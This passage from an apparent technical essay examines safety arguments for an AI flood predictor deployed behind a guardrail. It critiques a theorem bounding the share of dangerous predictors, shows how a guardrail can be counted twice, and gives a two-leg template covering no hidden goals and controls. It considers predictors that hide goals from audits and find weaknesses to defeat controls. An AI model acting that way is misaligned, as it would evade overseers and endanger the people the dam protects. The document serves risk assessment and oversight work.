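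The theorem still holds despite the objection, but the estimate of R_shell does not. R_shell cannot be smaller than the share of predictors whose goals make them dangerous, and the rarity of a pattern among random errors provides no information about that share.

Bengio and colleagues reasonably say it would be very surprising if a randomly initialized network could carry out a complex harmful plan. But R_shell also covers random networks that happen to be as accurate as a trained one. Random initialization almost never produces networks that accurate, so researchers cannot simply sample them and count the dangerous ones.

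The paper also offers a simpler result that does not depend on C_bad, for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the exact posterior. If deploying the exact posterior behind the guardrail would be safe, deploying the predictor becomes safe in the limit. The result does not show how close any real predictor is to that limit.

### Why the theorem is not separate from deployment

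Theorem 5.26 defines "dangerous" in terms of deployment behind the guardrail, so a predictor with a harmful goal does not count as dangerous if the guardrail would stop it. The theorem therefore does not bound the chance that a predictor has goals.

This makes it easy to count the guardrail twice. Suppose 5% of predictors would be dangerous without a guardrail, and the guardrail fails to stop 20% of them. Under the theorem's definition, 1% of predictors are then dangerous. An operator who multiplied this 1% by the 20% failure rate again would report a risk of 0.2%, which is five times too low.

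A change in deployment can also invalidate the estimate. If a company raises the guardrail's threshold or lets the predictor's answers start a pump, some predictors that were safe may become dangerous. Dismissing the reviewers could have the same effect, since the definition uses the expected consequences of releasing the answers, which depend on what people do with the answers. Any of these changes would require a new argument that R_shell is small.

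The algebra works for any set of predictors, so the theorem could instead bound the chance of getting a predictor with goals, regardless of how it is deployed. But the sparsity argument would then be much weaker, because it relies on a dangerous predictor having to make many coordinated errors to get harmful answers past the guardrail. A predictor can have a goal without making any of those errors.

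To keep the two arguments separate, operators should base the argument that the predictor has no goals on evidence about the predictor itself, such as records of its training signals and experiments on how often goals arise. They can then leave the built-in guardrail out of the argument based on controls. Omitting it weakens that argument only slightly, because the guardrail relies on the predictor's own risk estimates.

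### A template for the combined argument

A written template makes it harder to overlook what the two legs share. A dam authority might fill it in as follows (the numbers are illustrative).

| | No-goals leg | Controls leg |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | The chance that the predictor has goals is at most 10% | If it has goals, the chance that they cause a dam failure this year is at most 5% |
| **Evidence** | Records of every training signal, experiments on similar networks and an outside audit for hidden goals | Verified code for the answer format, and 60 simulated years with stand-ins and no dam failure |
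| **Capability range** | Predictors trained from scratch by the same method, up to the largest size studied | Predictors no more capable than the strongest stand-in and below the reviewers' capability ceiling |
| **Shared assumptions** | Nobody tampered with the data, and the audit does not use the model that reviews answers | The judge learned from different data, and its developers did not train the predictor |
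| **Withdraw if** | A training signal depended on the effects of answers, or similar networks often turn out to have goals | A stand-in causes a dam failure, the predictor exceeds the tested range or staff loosen the answer format |

The authority also needs an estimate of the chance that a shared failure undermines both the controls and the evidence that the predictor has no goals. If this chance is 1%, the total risk is about 1.5%.

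Bloomfield and Rushby recommend searching for "defeaters", reasons an argument might be wrong. Assessors must either answer each one or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. One defeater for the controls leg is that the predictor may be better than any stand-in at finding weaknesses. The authority could answer it by using a less capable predictor or by limiting answers to options that engineers have already approved. If it can do neither, it should not claim the 5%.

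If an investigation finds a hidden goal, the authority can no longer rely on the no-goals leg, and only the controls limit the risk. The chance that the predictor has goals rises from 10% to nearly 100%, and the risk from goals rises from 0.5% to at least 5%. The risk may be much higher, because a predictor that got past the first audit may also be able to defeat the controls. The authority should decide before deployment whether it would accept that risk. If not, it should stop using the predictor as soon as it withdraws the no-goals leg, and return to its conventional flood model and the engineers on duty.
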